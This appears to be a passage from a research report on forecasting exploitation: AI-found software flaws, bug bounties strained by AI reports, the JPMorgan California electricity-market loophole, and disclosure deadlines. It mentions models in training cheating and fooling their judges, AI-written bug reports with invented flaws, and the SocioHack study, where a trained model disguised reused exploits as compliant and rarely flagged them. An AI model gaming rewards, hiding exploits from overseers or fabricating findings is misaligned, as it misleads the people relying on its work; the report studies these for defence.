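Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) is the largest recent collection of figures on AI-found flaws. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 50% of the flaws Google judged AI had probably found let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google rated 58% of the AI-found flaws as medium risk and 39% as low risk, compared with 28% and 69% of the others.

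Google thinks much of the difference comes from people pointing their agents at critical systems instead of scanning software broadly, so it does not necessarily mean that AI is better at finding dangerous flaws. Public data also undercounts flaws found by AI, and finders may be more likely to mention AI when the flaw is impressive.

Attackers also don't use every dangerous flaw. Garrity counted 1,061 publicly identified flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery. By the middle of 2026, attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws in the same period. If the whole list is treated as a forecast, that percentage is its precision so far. It will probably rise, since evidence of an attack often appears long after a flaw becomes public. Among the flaws added to VulnCheck's list of known exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, the median delay was 80 days.

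The smart contract search reached a precision of one in two, although the sample is far too small for a firm comparison. There is good reason to expect higher precision for smart contracts, because the agents reported a flaw only if they could make money from it, and the money was in the contract itself. An attacker who exploits ordinary software still has to find a victim who runs it and has something worth stealing.

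Attackers may also use an AI-found flaw because its finder published it. Mascellino describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that an agent from Hacktron AI found on its own. One group of attackers used it within four days of the announcement, and five more followed within a week. These attacks show that the flaw was valuable, but they are weak evidence that attackers would have found it without the announcement.

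According to Google, attackers used an average of 18 newly exploited flaws a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Google attributes most of the increase to flaws that were already public, and suspects that AI tools may be helping attackers turn patches and published demonstrations into working exploits. It treats the confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws as an early indicator, not an established trend.

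If a forecaster counts every later attack as a correct prediction, a searcher can raise its score by publishing what it finds. Counting only attacks that began before publication would avoid this but leave fewer cases. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list in the first half of 2026, and about 116 of them showed signs of exploitation on or before the day they became public.

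## Bug bounties after the flood of AI reports

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find flaws in a system and report them privately. These outsiders do much the same job as a shadow agent, since they report exploits instead of using them. VPNCentral's *Google bug bounty payouts hit record $17 million in 2025* reports that Google alone paid more than 700 researchers in 2025.

A programme's rules begin with its scope, the list of systems that researchers may test. In 2025 Google's main programme covered nearly everything on domains such as google.com and youtube.com. Testing somebody else's computers without permission can be a crime, so programmes usually promise not to take legal action against researchers who stay within the rules. The researcher has to prove the flaw, normally with steps that let a reviewer reproduce it. The payment depends on how severe the reviewer judges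 the flaw to be and on how important the software is. If two people report the same flaw, usually only the first gets paid.

Checking the reports takes skilled people. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, described a team of seven experienced maintainers who received three or four reports a week. The team dismissed most reports quickly, but assessing one could occupy several members for hours or days.

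### How payment steers the search

Paying only for the first valid report rewards speed. Suppose one flaw pays $10,000 and takes 100 hours to find, with a 50% chance that somebody else reports it first. Another pays $500 and takes an hour to find with an AI tool, but the chance that somebody else reports it first is 80%. A researcher would earn an average of $50 an hour looking for flaws of the first kind and $100 an hour looking for the second, so one who wants money will look for the second.

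An attacker would compare the two flaws differently. A flaw that someone else has already found still works until the owner patches it, so an attacker doesn't have to be first. The price list also doesn't affect what either flaw is worth to them.

Programmes also change their rewards. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*, Google has cut rewards for the Chrome browser and raised those for Android, where it now favours flaws that matter most to users and that AI tools find hard to spot. The top reward, $1.5 million, is for a lasting takeover of a Pixel phone's security chip that requires no action by the owner. Some researchers will presumably move from Chrome to Android. The new rewards give attackers no reason to do the same, so a later drop in Chrome reports would be poor evidence that attackers had lost interest in Chrome.

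### What Google stopped

On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting new reports of "product vulnerabilities" in its open-source bug bounty. These are flaws in the code of projects that Google publishes, such as the programming language Go and the web toolkit Angular. The programme had run since August 2022 and paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*).

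Much of the programme continued. Google still accepts reports of supply-chain weaknesses, which could let an attacker tamper with how the software is built or distributed. The stop does not affect reports made before October 1, and a separate bounty may still accept reports of flaws in some code that affects Google Cloud. Google called the stop temporary but has promised only an update in the first quarter of 2027.

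Google said in a post on X that it froze its open-source bug bounty because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Markovic (2026), *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The Hacker News, a security news site, points out that the post gave no figures and did not say whether AI tools had produced the submissions.

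The link to AI is still well founded, because Google had complained about AI-generated reports in March. *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) recounts that some of those reports contained invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw. Others described real coding mistakes that no attacker could reach or that hardly mattered. A report can therefore describe the code accurately and still not qualify for a bounty.

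Google responded in March by dropping some of the smaller rewards and asking for stronger proof. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) presented this as a ban on AI-generated reports, but in the words it quotes, Google asks only for "higher-quality proof". The new rules evidently didn't reduce the load enough, since Google paused this part of the programme about six months later.

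### The cost of checking

A flood of reports can make a bounty worse even when researchers are finding more flaws. Suppose a team receives 100 reports, 20 of them valid, and spends three hours checking each one, for a total of 300 hours, or 15 per valid finding. If reports rise to 1,000 but valid ones only double to 40, checking them all takes 3,000 hours, or 75 per valid finding, five times as many as before.

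A team that still has only 300 hours can check 100 of the 1,000 reports. If it picks them at random, it will find about four valid ones. The team then learns of only a fifth as many flaws as before, even though researchers have found twice as many.

By contrast, HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other organisations, reports in a press release on Business Wire that submissions grew 76% in a year, to a record in March 2026, while the share confirmed as exploitable held steady at about 25%. If so, the work of checking per valid finding did not rise on average, but the total work rose by about three-quarters. HackerOne earns its money from bounties, so it has an interest in showing that they still work. An average over all its customers can also hide programmes that have fared much worse. Lee, HackerOne's head of operations, acknowledges in the post *Navigating the AI Wave* that public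 programmes have felt the surge more than private ones, and that those covering open-source code have had even higher submission rates.

Elastic, a software company that runs its bug bounty on HackerOne, used to receive 600 to 850 reports a year. In the first half of 2026, the number of AI-generated reports it received rose sharply. Its analysts spend most of their time on reports that they close as irrelevant or informative.

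Some smaller programmes have closed. According to Splunk, which sells security software, the company Superthread closed its bounty and another, Winston AI, closed its own temporarily. The Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies had funded since 2012 to reward people for reporting flaws in open-source code, also stopped taking submissions. It had awarded more than $1.5 million in total, according to CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026).

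### curl after the money stopped

The curl project ended its bounty on February 1, 2026, after a year of worsening reports. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) shows one that claimed a fault in a function that did not exist and a crash that did not happen. The project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub. *curl security moves again* (2026) calls that move a mistake, and curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards.

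Reports of invented flaws then largely disappeared, but in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that reports overall were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. The share that proved to be real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%, at least as high as in 2024.

| Programme | Change in reports | Share found valid |
|---|---|---|
| Google's open-source bounty, October 2026 | "Significant rise", no figure | A small minority of automated reports, no figure |
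| HackerOne's customers, March 2026 | Up 76% in a year | About 25% |
| curl without a bounty, April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

More advanced models were released in February, the same month that curl stopped paying, and Lee dates HackerOne's surge to their release. Better models alone may have improved the reports, so the improvement doesn't establish that money had attracted the bad ones. Google's experience fits the explanation about money, since it was still paying in September and most of its automated reports were invalid. But Google and curl may draw the line between valid and invalid differently, so their rates aren't strictly comparable.

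The evidence is clearer that ending the payments did not reduce the number of reports. In *The pressure*, Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg in May as saying he was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg's newsletter, *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026), reports that about ten arrived each day for several days in late October. People evidently search for flaws in curl for reasons other than money, perhaps to get public credit or to try out a tool.

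Accurate reports also make more work for maintainers. They can often reject an invented flaw quickly, but better reports take longer to assess, from hours to days per issue, according to Stenberg's October slides. The project can't avoid this work by ignoring reports written with AI. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) argues that leaving real flaws unfixed because of how somebody found them would betray curl's users.

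Many of the accurate reports describe bugs with no security consequences. On November 5, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a free service that curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The last report was wrong, and its suggested patch would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

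Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) were real defects, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of Anthropic's reviewed findings, which is close to the first figure but far above the second. The gap shows how much a measured success rate can depend on whether the reviewer asks if the code is wrong or if anyone could be harmed. It doesn't show that the firms were too generous, because they mostly reviewed findings that Anthropic's models had rated more severe.

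### Attempts to reduce the load

Elastic built an AI agent to sort its incoming reports. According to Kakavas, in *Agents vs. agents*, it costs $2 per report and matched human decisions 85% of the time after calibration against 3,300 real reports. Because most reports are invalid, a sorter can match most human decisions without finding a single flaw. In a programme where 25% of reports are valid, one that rejected everything would match 75% of the time. The share of valid reports that the agent rejects would be a more useful figure. People could also learn to write reports that such an agent accepts, as models in training learned to write answers that fooled their judges.

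HackerOne now ranks reports partly by who sent them, giving priority to researchers with a record of valid, reproducible and original findings. HackerOne's chief executive acknowledges in an opinion piece, *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (Sprague, 2026), that everyone else waits longer. Lee reports "meaningful improvements" from the sorting system but gives no measurements. If a newcomer finds a serious flaw, the delay gives attackers more time to find it too.

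Google suggests that researchers who can no longer submit open-source flaws try its other bounties or its patch rewards. Its *Patch Rewards Program Rules* offer money for changes that demonstrably improve the security of certain open-source projects. Paying for patches makes sense if fixing flaws is the bottleneck. At curl, though, the fix is usually quick once the maintainers have confirmed the flaw, so a ready-made patch would save them only the easier part of the work. They would also have to check that the patch was right, as the one from OSS-Scanner shows.

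Since October 26, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, expects this to spread the work among more people without reducing the work per report. The change applies to most submissions, because the team could quickly rate more than 90% of recent ones below high severity. Attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws before a fix reaches users, which Stenberg saw no way to avoid.

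Owners can also search their own code before outsiders do. Keverenge reports that an internal Google agent has found more than 500 flaws of one common type in the company's web applications. A company that runs its own search can decide how many findings to generate and check at a time. Volunteers who receive 45 findings in one email can't, although Stenberg expected that others with similar tools would otherwise have reported the same flaws separately.

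### Google's bounty for AI products

Google also pays up to $20,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products, through a dedicated programme it launched in 2025. The programme covers attacks that change a victim's account or data, or leak private information. OffSeq's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* notes that the programme excludes prompt injections, alignment problems and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Users are supposed to report all three through the products themselves.

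Before launching the new programme, Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related issues under its older bounties, according to its Japanese-language post *AI の最前線を守るために*. A single event in Tokyo in 2025 brought in more than 70 reports on AI and paid over $400,000, or very roughly $5,700 per report.

These findings may help predict how attackers would use an AI product to steal data from its users. They are much less useful for predicting how people will get a model to help with something harmful, because the programme doesn't pay anyone to look for that.

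Jailbreaks would fit awkwardly into an ordinary bounty. A maintainer can fix a bug in curl and close the report, but blocking one prompt may leave many similar ones that still work. A bounty that pays for the first valid report of a flaw therefore needs a rule for when two prompts exploit the same flaw.

### Do paid findings predict attacks?

Many valid findings are unlikely ever to be exploited. Stenberg complains that AI models find bugs in combinations of curl's options that hardly anyone would use in a real program. The project still has to treat some of these as vulnerabilities, because another body can issue the official record if the project refuses.

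Duplicate reports earn no bounty, but they may be better evidence of what attackers will find. Lee attributes many of them to researchers who run AI code scanners on the same public projects. If five people with ordinary tools report the same flaw within a month, an attacker with those tools would probably find it too. Bounty platforms could use their records to estimate how often flaws are rediscovered, which would update the two estimates from 2017. They would have to separate independent discoveries from copies, since researchers also learn from one another. Stenberg describes people feeding each newly announced curl fix to their models to look for similar mistakes, which attackers can also do.

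Sprague warns that people who rely on the same few models will all miss the same flaws, and that capable attackers will look for those flaws. The argument is reasonable, though it suits HackerOne's business of selling access to human researchers. A bounty full of AI-assisted reports may forecast attacks by people using similar models quite well, but forecast those by an unusually skilled attacker badly.

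Testing this would require flaws that stayed open after they were reported. Sprague says such flaws are becoming more common. HackerOne's customers fix critical flaws about 70% faster than a year ago, but their backlog of unresolved ones has grown. Researchers could compare that backlog with later attacks if the companies were willing to disclose which known flaws attackers had used.

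## Market surveillance and the search for loopholes in market rules

Unlike bug bounty hunters, most people who look for abuse in financial and electricity markets study trades that have already happened. This work is called market surveillance. A shadow agent would instead search the rules for profitable gaps before anyone traded on them.

US rules for futures exchanges, reproduced by CustomsMobile in February 2026, are mostly about surveillance. An exchange must monitor trading in real time, be able to reconstruct trades, and continually evaluate data on individual traders to detect and prevent manipulation. CME Group, a large exchange company, lists similar tasks in *Market Surveillance*. Its staff watch prices and large positions and check that traders stay within position limits. They also review new products, which is closer to searching the rules for loopholes.

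Surveillance can catch a trader who exploits a flaw nobody predicted, because an unusual profit may be visible before anyone understands its cause. But someone has to exploit the flaw first. The authorities have published unusually detailed information about one costly case, which involved the bank JPMorgan and California's electricity market.

### How a power plant could be paid twice

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs the state's grid and its wholesale electricity market. Plant owners submit bids for the next day, and software picks the cheapest combination of plants. A second market adjusts the schedule on the day itself. The market price doesn't reflect the fixed costs of starting a plant and keeping it running at its lowest output, so a plant the software switches on could lose money. CAISO therefore pays the difference between a plant's bids and its market revenue,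 a payment called bid cost recovery.

FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes how a JPMorgan subsidiary used it. FERC, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, regulates US wholesale electricity markets. The subsidiary had acquired the rights to several old gas-fired plants when JPMorgan took over the failing bank Bear Stearns in 2008, and it took on two more units at Huntington Beach in January 2010. Next-day prices averaged $30 to $35 per megawatt-hour, which was usually less than the old plants cost to run. For eight months, the Huntington Beach units rarely ran and lost money. The company could earn little from the plants honestly, just as models in training could earn little reward honestly on the hard problems where they cheated most.

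In September 2010 the company began offering a plant's minimum output at the highest price the rules allowed, which was twice the estimated cost, and any further output at the lowest, minus $30. A negative price is an offer to pay CAISO to take the energy. The two prices together looked cheap, so the software scheduled the plant for high output. On the day of delivery, the company asked slightly more than the market price for the extra energy, and the software usually cut the plant back to its minimum.

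This was profitable because of a formula, which CAISO's *Tariff Revision and Request for Expedited Treatment* (2011) explains. CAISO was supposed to subtract a plant's next-day market revenue before paying bid cost recovery, but it counted revenue only for energy the plant had delivered. In simplified form, it calculated

delivered share = (actual output − minimum output) / (scheduled output − minimum output).

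The share is zero for a plant running at minimum output, so CAISO subtracted nothing, not even the revenue from the minimum output the plant had delivered.

One Huntington Beach unit bid $8,199 for its first 91 megawatt-hours, about twice the estimated cost of $4,100. At a market price of $32, that energy would earn about $2,900. Leaving aside the energy above the minimum, CAISO should have added $5,300 to bring the total up to the bid. With the delivered share at zero, CAISO would pay the full $8,199, and the company would also keep the $2,900.

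On September 22, 2010, one of the units earned $71,962 in the market and spent $106,567 on gas and other operating costs. Bid cost recovery of $159,987 turned that loss into a profit of $125,382. By March 2011 the two units had lost $7.6 million at market prices and received $34.6 million in bid cost recovery.

The company's employees also made a forecast in October 2010, when they sent executives a spreadsheet projecting profits of $1.5 billion to $2 billion through 2018 if the strategy worked at all the California plants. The projected profits depended on nobody fixing the formula, and CAISO fixed it five months later.

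CAISO had tested this part of the rules before the market opened in 2009. Its simulations showed that counting revenue from all scheduled energy could leave some generators underpaid, so it decided to count only revenue from delivered energy. This change addressed a real problem but created the gap that JPMorgan later used. The tests checked whether honest generators would recover their costs, but they did not have a simulated generator search for its most profitable bids. Such a search might well have found the gap, because exploiting it took little more than choosing a few prices.

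### What the monitors noticed

In January 2011 CAISO's staff saw that bid cost recovery for December had reached $16 million, compared with $5 million to $11 million in previous months. In mid-February the Department of Market Monitoring, a unit within CAISO that watches for abuse and design flaws, noticed that several plants were receiving abnormally large payments. Some had almost doubled their registered costs for running at minimum output. The staff worked out the cause in March.

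By then the bidding practice accounted for about $57 million, or 43%, of the $132 million that CAISO had paid in bid cost recovery from August to February. CAISO notes that the overpayment was small compared with its $9 billion market, which may help explain why it went unnoticed for months. A loophole that raised the payments by only a few percent could have lasted much longer.

The monitors also asked the company why it bid this way. According to FERC, the company's representatives said they wanted CAISO to select the plants and to be able to respond to prices on the day. They did not mention bid cost recovery. The payment records were better evidence of the company's aim than its explanation.

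Under the new rule, whenever a plant ran below its schedule, CAISO would subtract the revenue for all the plant's scheduled energy above minimum output. CAISO kept the change narrow so that other generators could still adjust their bids freely. The rule took effect on March 26, a day after the filing reached FERC.

### How the bidding changed after the patch

The bids stopped for about ten days. On April 1 some of the same plants began submitting a modified version, as CAISO's *Tariff Revision and Request for Waiver of Sixty Day Notice Requirements* (2011) reported that June. The new bids earned little at first, but over the next two months several variations led to excessive payments.

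The March patch had corrected how CAISO counted revenue, but CAISO still left negative bid prices out of a plant's total bid cost when the plant didn't deliver the energy. Those prices should have lowered the total. Another variation took advantage of the software scheduling only one day at a time. A plant running at high output late in the evening can't slow down instantly, so for the hours just after midnight CAISO had to pay the company's bid of $999 per megawatt-hour, while the market price was about $12.

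Models in training also moved to another exploit soon after researchers blocked the first. In the electricity case, the search continued for more than a year. FERC's investigators counted 12 strategies in California and the Midwest, 10 of which began during the investigation. The two grid operators made five urgent rule changes in 2011 and 2012 because of the company's bids.

The company learned partly by trial and error on the real markets. It received daily reports of what the software had awarded, and FERC's investigators concluded that these tests let it predict later awards fairly reliably. Failed tests lost little compared with what successful ones earned. In February 2011, for example, the company tried alternating low and high bids in the Midwest and lost $139,000 in a day, because the software there withheld the extra payments while a plant was changing its output.

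A month earlier, the company had used a similar pattern in California, where the software did make those payments. So one grid operator had already closed a gap that the other had left open. Comparing the two sets of rules would have been an easy way to find the gap without predicting anything about JPMorgan.

One later rule also gives an unusual view of how an optimizer behaves after a patch. When the grid needed particular plants for reliability, the rule let CAISO pay them the market rate instead of their bids. CAISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013) reports that the rule saved $227 million in 2012, almost all of it from JPMorgan's plants. CAISO could calculate this because JPMorgan kept submitting high bids. But JPMorgan was challenging CAISO's use of the rule, so it may have kept bidding high in the hope of getting paid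 later.

### The settlement

On July 30, 2013, FERC approved a $410 million settlement in which the JPMorgan subsidiary agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and give up $125 million in alleged unjust profits, of which $124 million went to California's electricity customers. The subsidiary admitted the facts about its bids but neither admitted nor denied that the bids broke the law.

FERC's general ban on manipulation covers conduct intended to deceive, so FERC did not have to show that every strategy broke a specific market rule. Its investigators concluded that the bids "falsely appeared economic" to the software. FERC argues that no list of prohibited activities can be complete, because nobody can foresee every method that traders will invent.

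This is a reason not to depend entirely on searching the rules. A regulator that can punish unforeseen conduct and recover the money has some protection against flaws that a search misses, whereas the victims of a smart contract theft may never find the thief. But California's customers waited more than two years for their money, and recovering it required a long investigation of an identifiable company.

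Misuse of bid cost recovery continued after the patches and the penalty. RTO Insider's *CAISO Department of Market Monitoring (DMM)* reports that FERC later approved fines against Sonoran West Solar Holdings, which had given CAISO misleading figures for how much charge its batteries held. Those figures led to undue bid cost recovery payments. The old gas plants in the JPMorgan case had no batteries, so a list of flaws based only on that case would probably have missed this one.

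### The duty to report a flaw

Regulations from FERC (2020) require electricity market monitors to go beyond ordinary surveillance and evaluate existing and proposed market rules. If a monitor has reason to believe that there is a design flaw that a rule change could fix, the monitor must send FERC a written referral describing the flaw, its consequences and a possible remedy.

If the monitor believes that sharing the report more widely could lead to exploitation, it may send the report only to the grid operator and FERC. The monitor must explain why nobody else should see it yet. The regulations set no deadline for making it public.

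These monitors resemble shadow agents in several ways. They have full access to the operator's market data, and they may not trade in the market or hold a significant financial interest in a company that does. The operator can't change their reports. They can recommend a new rule but can't put it into effect.

However, monitors have a stronger duty to report flaws than to search for them. CAISO (2017) requires its monitors to review market rules, but they need not evaluate every rule. They must report on the parts they think deserve scrutiny. If nobody suspects a formula, monitors can therefore leave a flaw in it unreported without failing in their duty. The formula that JPMorgan used had been written to solve a different problem.

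Confidential reports also make the monitors' forecasts hard for outsiders to score, since the public record may show neither the warning nor the attack it prevented. But FERC receives both the reports of design flaws and the reports of suspected manipulation, so it could check how many of the flaws that traders used had already appeared in a monitor's report.

### Simulated traders that learn to manipulate

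Researchers have built simulated markets in which software learns to trade by trial and error. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) studies benchmarks, the published reference values used to set payments in many contracts. Its simulated market had many background traders following simple fixed strategies and one trader with outside holdings whose value depended on the benchmark. That trader used either a simple strategy or one learned by reinforcement learning.

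The manipulator did worse in the market but gained more from its outside holdings. The traders as a group also did worse in the market, but their total gains rose when the manipulator's benchmark profit was included. That profit came from people holding the opposite side of the benchmark, some of whom might never have traded in the market.

JPMorgan also made bids that lost money at market prices in order to trigger larger payments elsewhere. A monitor who looked only at trading profits would have seen a loss in both cases, so it helps to know what else a trader stands to gain.

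Learning agents can also raise prices together. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020), simple learning algorithms set prices against one another in a simulated market. They learned to charge more than competitive prices without communicating, so an investigator looking for messages between the sellers would have found none. When one algorithm cut its price, the others responded with low prices for a while and then gradually returned to high ones.

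Surveillance that doesn't stop manipulation can still make it less profitable. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a review of risks from interacting AI agents, describes Wang and Wellman's 2020 simulation of spoofing, which is placing orders that the trader plans to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. The simulated spoofer could adapt to evade a series of improved detectors, but its spoofing became less effective as it did so. The review cautions that more sophisticated strategies could still emerge.

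These simulations produce conduct that resembles real manipulation, but most of the real examples predate the simulations. Shearer and Rauterberg mention the 2011 scandal over LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark, as the event that drew attention to the problem. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) cites evidence of wash trading (sham trades that inflate a market's apparent volume) in shares and cryptocurrencies. Its simulated traders receive rewards for trading often, which builds in some of the behaviour the researchers want to study.

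The resemblance is evidence that learning agents can reproduce known kinds of manipulation, but much weaker evidence that they can forecast new ones. No agent in the benchmark simulation, however capable, could have found the flaw in CAISO's payment formula, because the simulation contained no such formula. To make a forecast for a particular market, researchers would need a copy of its actual rules and software, and would have to record the results before comparing them with later enforcement cases.

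### Training a model on the rules of society

SocioHack comes closer to this by using real regulations. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* introduced it in June 2026 as a set of 72 simulated institutions. For 32 of them, the researchers took a regulation, removed the amendments that had closed its loopholes, and tested whether a language model would find the same loopholes again. The other 40 contain planted loopholes, half in realistic settings and half in invented worlds.

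The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, receives the rules and how the simulation will score the outcome, then writes a plan. A second language model works out the plan's consequences from a fixed description of the institution. Reinforcement learning rewards plans that score well. Nobody tells the model to look for loopholes. When it exploits one, the simulation adds a rule against it and training continues.

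The researchers compared this with three methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. On the 32 historical regulations, the results were:

| Search method | Historical amendments matched (recall) | Plans that matched an amendment (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate attempts | 54% | 84% |
| Repeated prompting with the new rules added | 43% | 79% |
| Evolving a population of prompts | 53% | 79% |
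| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 91% |

These figures come closer than most simulations to measuring how well a plan forecasts real exploitation, but a plan counts as correct if it uses any loophole that the authorities later closed, even if people used other loopholes more. A plan can also match several amendments at once. In a simulation of airline tickets, one plan combined enough tricks to match nine of the ten amendments. A regulator would have learned a lot about the rules from that plan, but little about which trick to expect first.

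The model may also have read about some of the historical loopholes before the experiment, since the researchers took them from public records. Memory can't easily explain the results in the invented worlds, where many separate attempts by the untrained model found 61% of the planted loopholes and reinforcement learning found only 52%. Reinforcement learning had a clear advantage only on the historical regulations. The researchers think this is because real regulations contain several interacting gaps, while there is little left to find once the model has used a planted loophole.

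In a simulation of US drug patents, the order of discovery also seemed to follow the order of real reforms. The first patch closed a loophole that Congress had closed in 2003. The next ones restricted payments that delay cheaper drugs, a practice that the Supreme Court had opened to legal challenge in 2013. Later patches resembled bills that Congress has not passed. This is only one case, and the model may have known about the bills because they were already public.

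### What happened as the patches accumulated

The researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the historical simulations, and the model kept finding loopholes until the end. Later plans often used the same mechanism as earlier ones but described it in language that appeared to comply with the new rules, which would make them harder for a regulator to recognise.

The highest scores usually came early, though, and many of the later plans earned less. The patches may therefore have made the exploits less valuable even though they didn't end the search. Similarly, CAISO's first patch removed most of the profit from the original strategy but left enough for the company to keep looking.

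Multiplying the penalties in the simulation by up to 20 delayed the first successful loophole but hardly changed how many the model eventually found. This is weak evidence about fines in real markets, where a company can also lose its right to trade. For example, FERC suspended the JPMorgan subsidiary's right to sell at market-based rates for six months in 2013, over a separate violation.

The model also judged its own plans poorly, flagging only 37% of the loopholes it had found as exploitative when the researchers asked it to review them. Models often refused when the researchers asked directly for loopholes, but almost never when asked only to achieve a high score. A regulator who openly asks a model for loopholes could therefore get fewer answers than a trader who asks it for the most profitable plan.

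### Searching tax law before advisers do

Shelter Check is a proposal by the legal scholar Andrew Blair-Stanek and colleagues to use AI to find tax-avoidance schemes before tax advisers do. If it worked, a government could close a loophole before anyone had built a business on it. Advisers could use the same kind of search to find schemes for their clients, so the benefit depends partly on who finds a scheme first and how quickly the government can respond.

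Slow rule changes may be a bigger obstacle in tax law than in California's electricity market, where CAISO had a new rule in force a day after filing it. Changing a tax statute requires legislation, and advisers could profit from a list of schemes until it passed. SocioHack recommends testing a rule before it takes effect and having experts check any loophole the model proposes. This largely avoids the problem, because nobody can profit from a gap in a rule that isn't yet in force.

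## Disclosing a found flaw without arming attackers

A government can test a rule before it takes effect, but most software is already running on other people's machines when someone finds a flaw in it. The maintainer needs to know where the flaw is and how to trigger it, and an attacker can use almost the same information. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes the details only after a fix is available or a deadline passes. Anthropic and Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days, changed their deadlines in November 2026.

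### One finding from discovery to publication

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets new rules for reports sent from January 1, 2027. Suppose Claude finds a serious flaw in an open-source program. An outside security firm reproduces it, rates its severity and writes a report. The maintainer receives the report, with a suggested patch if Anthropic has one. If the maintainer hasn't replied after 15 days, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator.

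The deadline for a flaw of high or critical severity is 30 days, which here means February 10. Other flaws get 45 days. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, which in this case would move the deadline to February 24. If there is still no patch by then, Anthropic intends to publish. If the patch comes out in time, Anthropic will generally wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that people have time to install the patch. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days, with a possible extension of seven more.

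In the policy, Anthropic also promises details at the deadline or after a patch, "whichever comes first", which seems to contradict the 30-day wait. Garrity pointed out the same conflict in the previous version. Anthropic may mean that it will publish a short notice first and the full details later.

Project Zero's *90+30 policy* used to give vendors 90 days to release a patch and users another 30 days to install it. On November 13, Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, replaced this with a fixed date 90 days after the report, whether or not a patch exists. The table shows the day on which full details of a serious flaw would normally come out, counted from the report and without extensions:

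| Policy | Patch on day 20 | Patch on day 83 | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 50 | 113 | 90 |
| Project Zero now | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Project Zero from February 2, 2027 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Project Zero from January 3, 2028 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 65 | 128 | 90 |
| Anthropic, reports from 2027 | 50 | 30 | 30 |

Under Project Zero's old rule, a vendor that patched just before the deadline got extra weeks of secrecy. The new fixed disclosure date removes that reward, but it also ends arguments about whether a flaw counts as fixed. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, and Silvanovich writes that negotiating over each one was becoming unmanageable. The team has also dropped its 14-day grace period, though it may still make rare exceptions, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre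 and Meltdown.

A disclosure deadline puts pressure on maintainers only if the finder keeps to it. In June, Garrity counted ten findings on Anthropic's ledger that had passed the 90-day limit without publication, and 168 more were due to reach it within a month. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledges that some serious findings were still overdue in November and gives their maintainers another 30 days.

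### Why a patch reveals the flaw

A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. If it adds a check on the length of some input, anyone who compares the old and new versions can see where the old one accepted input that was too long. People who haven't installed the patch are then exposed to anyone who can read it. The comparison is easy with open-source code. With other software, attackers have to compare compiled programs, which used to take an expert much longer.

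Silvanovich argues that language models have shortened the work of turning a patch into an exploit so much that defenders should assume an exploit exists as soon as the patch does. In that case, keeping the details secret for 30 more days protects few people and may create a false sense of security. Silvanovich calls the assumption imperfect and gives no measurements.

A public description of a flaw can be enough for an attacker to exploit it. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports that in 2024 an agent using GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known flaws when it had their public descriptions, and one when it didn't. Current models can find far more flaws without help, but a description still saves them the search.

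Sometimes attackers can read a fix before anyone can install it. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) describes a record that linked to a fix in a project's public code before any released version included it.

Organisations are often slow to install patches as well. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to use. If this measures how long organisations take to install patches, Anthropic's 30-day wait will usually end before they have finished. The wait may still hold off less capable attackers, but it also leaves defenders without details that could help them recognise an attack. Anthropic's policy allows earlier publication when that would help defenders against an ongoing attack.

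### The case for shorter deadlines

Project Zero (2019) justified disclosure deadlines partly by the chance that an attacker already knows about the same flaw. Project Zero and Anthropic both now think that chance has grown. Anthropic reports a rising rate of rediscovery but doesn't give a figure, though the size of the increase is very important.

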